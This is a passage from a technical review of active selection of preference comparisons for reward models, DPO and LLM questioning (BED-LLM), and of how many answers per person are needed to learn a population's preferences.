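Under Zhao and Jun's lower bound, any method that is reliably right 95% of the time needs at least 1,500 answers on average in this example. Their upper bound is far higher, since the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives about 1.9 million answers. The confidence ranges in the proof are valid only if the questions don't depend on earlier answers, so the method ends by repeating every question from its main rounds.

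Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They learned only a linear reward, using fixed features from a small language model, in batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design did well early on but then fell behind. They compared accuracy at equal numbers of labels, so the result does not directly show what percentage of labels the rule saves.

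When they used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses, two larger reward models also scored the greedy rule's picks highest on average, although some differences were within the margin of error.

### D-optimal selection for direct preference optimization

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply D-optimal design to the language model itself. They treat the network's last layer as a linear function of fixed features. From the remaining pairs, the system selects for labeling the one that best combines near-even odds of either response being preferred with an uncertain difference in reward.

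They prove that the largest error in any pair's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first response) falls in proportion to d/√n after n labels, apart from logarithmic factors. Besides linearity, they assume logistic noise, bounded features and weights, and independent answers. Because each prompt can be labelled only once, they also need a diversity assumption, that the pairs already used were never much more informative than the best of those left. They give no way to check how well a dataset satisfies this assumption.

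The theorem guarantees little for networks of realistic size. Kveton and colleagues' language models have d = 4,096 features. With β = 1, their assumptions already limit the error to 2. Even if the hidden constants are 1, the theorem's d/√n bound falls below 2 only after about 4 million labels, and their dataset had 5,000 prompts.

Kveton and colleagues got their clearest saving in an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled images that they turned into comparisons. One version of their method needed fewer than 8,192 comparisons to reach the error that random selection reached with 32,768. This version looked at all the labels before choosing a subset, so it saves computing time but doesn't reduce annotators' work. The version that requests labels as it goes was never worse than random selection on the largest error, and it beat random selection on every measure with larger samples.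 In tests with two real language models, the methods did not rank clearly by accuracy. The researchers think many of the responses were too similar in quality to tell apart.

### Close calls or clear differences?

The choice of rule can change which pair the annotators see. Suppose the system estimates that the reward is between 1.0 and 1.4 for response X, between 0.8 and 1.2 for Y, and between −1.0 and 0.5 for Z.

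| Pair | Reward difference | Remaining uncertainty | Highest plausible chance that people prefer the first | Range of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | −0.2 to 0.6 | **0.2** | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| X, Z | 0.5 to 2.4 | −0.5 | **0.92** | 0.29 |
| Y, Z | 0.3 to 2.2 | −0.3 | 0.90 | **0.33** |

Zhao and Jun's rule selects X and Y, the only pair whose order is unsettled. The InfoMax rule selects Y and Z, the pair for which the probability of the answer is least certain. The DeltaUCB rule from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selects X and Z, because X might be much better than Z.

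Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open-weight language models answer each prompt and used various rules to select two of the 30 responses for labelling. Their other new rule, DRTS, draws two reward functions at random from the system's current belief and selects the best response according to one and the worst according to the other. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. The table shows how much DPO raised the model's average score on four benchmarks, and how much separate reward-model training raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

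| Selection rule | After DPO | As a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| large against small model, no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 labels selected by either new rule than with 60,000 selected at random. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match training on the complete dataset without active selection. Random selection was also competitive for reward models, perhaps because they benefit from variety.

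The two older rules in the table come with theorems, but the new ones do not. Double Thompson sampling, a method for dueling bandits, found good responses, as its theory predicts. But it then mostly compared good responses with each other, and the language model learned little from those comparisons. Under logistic noise, the answer to a close comparison is nearly random, and each pair here gets only one label, so the errors are not averaged out. Similarly, Ge and colleagues proved that in passive learning, no method can guarantee accurate predictions from a reasonable number of noisy answers if the comparisons it is given may all be near-ties.

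The last row of the table makes the saving harder to interpret. The rule in that row pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and labels the first as preferred without collecting any judgments. After DPO, models trained on these pairs did slightly better than those trained using any rule that collected labels. Much of the benefit for DPO may therefore come from training on a clear contrast rather than from learning what people prefer. However, a reward model trained on the same pairs did much worse than one trained on randomly selected comparisons.

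A language model supplied all the labels by scoring each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. To compare the rules, Melikidze and colleagues generated and scored every response in advance. The experiment therefore shows how many labels the training needs, but not how much a project with human annotators would save overall.

### When random selection does as well

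*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting comparisons during online DPO, in which the language model being trained also writes the responses. The selection method keeps the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then labels the pairs of responses whose implied rewards differ most. The experiments used several AI judges and trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions.

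Training on selected pairs instead of random ones did not consistently improve how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's. With one judge, GPT-5-mini, selected pairs did worse than random ones. Each round of selecting pairs and updating the model also took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

Selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with a safety-specific judge, random selection reduced accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, as a few runs collapsed while others were fine. With selected pairs, the change was close to zero on average and varied little. The judge's preference alone would not be enough to detect such collapses, since with a weak judge some models won more than 90% of comparisons even though their benchmark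 accuracy had fallen by more than 10 points.

Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues both tested rules that favour large differences in reward, but only Melikidze and colleagues found a large saving. One likely reason is that they drew responses from thirty models of very different sizes, which produce both good and bad responses to the same prompt, whereas two responses from one model are often similar. Oh and colleagues also suggest that a pretrained model needs only slight steering, and that random pairs of its own responses already provide enough information for this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji et al., 2025) reports an intermediate saving, matching ordinary DPO with about half as many preference labels.

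### Assumptions that fail for deep networks

The theorems of Zhao and Jun and of Kveton and colleagues assume that the features are fixed. This holds if developers freeze a network and train only its last layer, as Zhao and Jun did. When training changes the whole network, an uncertainty measure calculated from earlier features may no longer describe the current model. *ActiveDPO* criticises the assumption of a linear reward for this task and proposes a selection rule meant for non-linear rewards.

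The theorems also assume that some set of weights predicts every answer probability correctly. A pool of annotators with different preferences may violate this assumption even if each has a linear utility function, because an average of logistic curves is generally not logistic. The assumption that errors are independent is also a problem. In Zhao and Jun's proof, the system can ask about a pair repeatedly until the errors average out, but a public dataset usually has one label per pair, so selecting the pair again would only return the same label.

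Even a perfect guarantee for the reward model wouldn't extend to the language model trained with it. The theorems limit errors on a given list of pairs, but further training moves the language model towards responses that aren't on the list. Zhao and Jun say that how a better reward model affects the final language model is an open question.

### Language models that choose their own questions

A language model can also question its own user, for example to find out which films they like. Here the system has no list of options with scores, and even the possible utility functions are hard to write down. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use the language model to supply everything that the information-gain formula needs:

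1. The model writes a varied set of hypotheses about the user, such as paragraphs describing different tastes in film.
2. The system discards each hypothesis under which the model considers one of the user's earlier answers too unlikely, and treats the rest as equally probable.
3. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
4. For each question and hypothesis, the model gives the probability of each answer from a user who fits that hypothesis.
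5. The system calculates the information gain of each question from these probabilities and asks the best one.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the last step with a game in which the system must guess a celebrity. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, but only 0.17 bits once the celebrity is known, so it provides 0.80 bits of information about who the celebrity is. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits but provides only 0.01 bits of information, because 0.88 bits remain even when the celebrity is known.

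They tested the method on the game 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories and a second language model giving the answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the target.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| model simply asks questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| most even split of hypotheses | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| least predictable answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
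| information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| information gain without step 2 | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Choosing questions by information gain raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over letting the model ask its own questions, across six models and three categories. The last row shows how much the filter matters. Without it, the model's hypotheses often contradict answers it has already received, so the gain is calculated from a false belief. Showing the model the same candidate questions and asking it to pick the most informative one also worked less well than calculating the gain, with a success rate of 70% for animals.

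Choudhury and colleagues tested film recommendations on 200 simulated users, each a language model following a written profile. The system asked each user five multiple-choice questions, then recommended ten films. Choosing questions by information gain led to higher ratings than letting the model decide what to ask, even when a different language model played the user. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer brought no improvement this time.

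All of these users were simulated, but two forerunners of BED-LLM were tested with real people. GATE (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) prompts a language model to ask its user questions, without calculating each question's value. In experiments, the answers were often more informative than instructions the users had written, and users reported less effort. In OPEN (Handa and colleagues, 2024), a language model identifies relevant features and phrases the questions, while a Bayesian model of the user's preferences determines what to ask. In user studies, OPEN did better than earlier methods that used only a language model or only a Bayesian model. These results support questioning by language models in general, but they don't show how well BED-LLM's hypotheses and predicted answers fit real users.

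The convergence guarantees for halving and information gain do not apply to BED-LLM, because they assume a fixed set of utility functions and a correct response model. BED-LLM's set of hypotheses changes during the conversation, and its response model is a language model's estimate of how people answer. Drawing more hypotheses gives a more precise estimate of the information gain under that response model, but does not correct the model's errors. Like a version space, the filter can also exclude the right description of the user for the rest of the conversation after one careless answer.

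The calculation requires many calls to the language model before each question. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) and *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore train models to ask informative questions directly. The second paper uses information gain as the training reward, and its trained model also asked better questions in domains it was not trained on.

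### One or two questions per person

RLHF may involve thousands of annotators, and developers often don't record who gave which answer, so in effect they have one answer from each of many unknown people. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, investigate what such data can reveal about a population. They assume that each person has a linear utility function and answers without error, and that the system can construct a comparison with any trade-off between features. They choose questions at random instead of adapting them to earlier answers, so the issue is how many answers each person gives.

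One answer per person is enough to learn the population's average weights. Each answer can be represented by an arrow of length one pointing from the features of the rejected option towards those of the chosen one. If a single person answered many random questions, the parts of the arrows perpendicular to that person's weights would cancel, and the average arrow would point in the direction of the weights, with a known length (0.64 with two features). Averaging one arrow from each of many people therefore gives their average weights. This requires on the order of d/ε² people for d features and an error of ε. Since utilities are linear, the average weights determine which option has the highest average utility.

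But one answer per person can't show how much people disagree. Suppose half the people in one population want long chatbot responses and half want short ones, and nobody cares about tone. In a second population, half want a formal tone and half want an informal one, and nobody cares about length. Every comparison that differs in both length and tone splits both populations evenly, so no survey with one question per person can distinguish the two populations.

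Asking each person two questions can distinguish people who care only about length from people who care only about tone. Suppose one response in each question is much longer than the other, and this longer response is slightly more formal in the first question but slightly less formal in the second. People who care only about length choose the longer response both times or the shorter one both times, while people who care only about tone choose the longer response once and the shorter one once. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that two random comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights, and they extend this result to answers with logistic noise.

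This impossibility result depends on people wanting opposite things. In the flat-hunting example, everyone prefers a shorter commute and a lower rent, and one error-free answer per person would also reveal their disagreement. The share of people who answer that w is above a threshold equals the share whose w is above it, so asking different people about different thresholds reveals the whole distribution of w.

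A distribution that can be identified in principle may still be impractical to estimate. Ge, Halpern and colleagues describe the distribution by its moments. The first is the average, the second adds the spread, and higher ones capture finer details such as asymmetry. Asking each person two questions is enough to estimate the second moment, with a number of people that grows in proportion to the number of features, d, apart from logarithmic factors. For the third moment, the bound on the number of people grows like d² with three questions per person, but like (d + 1)¹¹ with two. With ten features, these factors are 100 and about 285 billion. The larger one is only an upper limit, and a better method might need far fewer people.

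The spread in utility across people matters if a developer wants to avoid responses that please most people and appal the rest. The developer can account for it by using the average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation as the objective. Under the paper's bounds, halving the error in this objective takes 16 times as many people, compared with four times for the average alone.

A single question about strength of preference can replace the two comparisons. If people say whether they prefer one response to another by more than a fixed margin, one answer per person is enough to identify the whole distribution for almost any margin. Ge, Halpern and colleagues do not estimate how many people this would take.

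All these results scale each person's weights to length one, because comparisons cannot show whether one person cares more about the outcome than another. The "average" therefore treats everyone's preferences as equally strong. Developers who discard annotators' identities cannot estimate the second moment, however many comparisons they collect, because doing so requires linking two answers to the same person.
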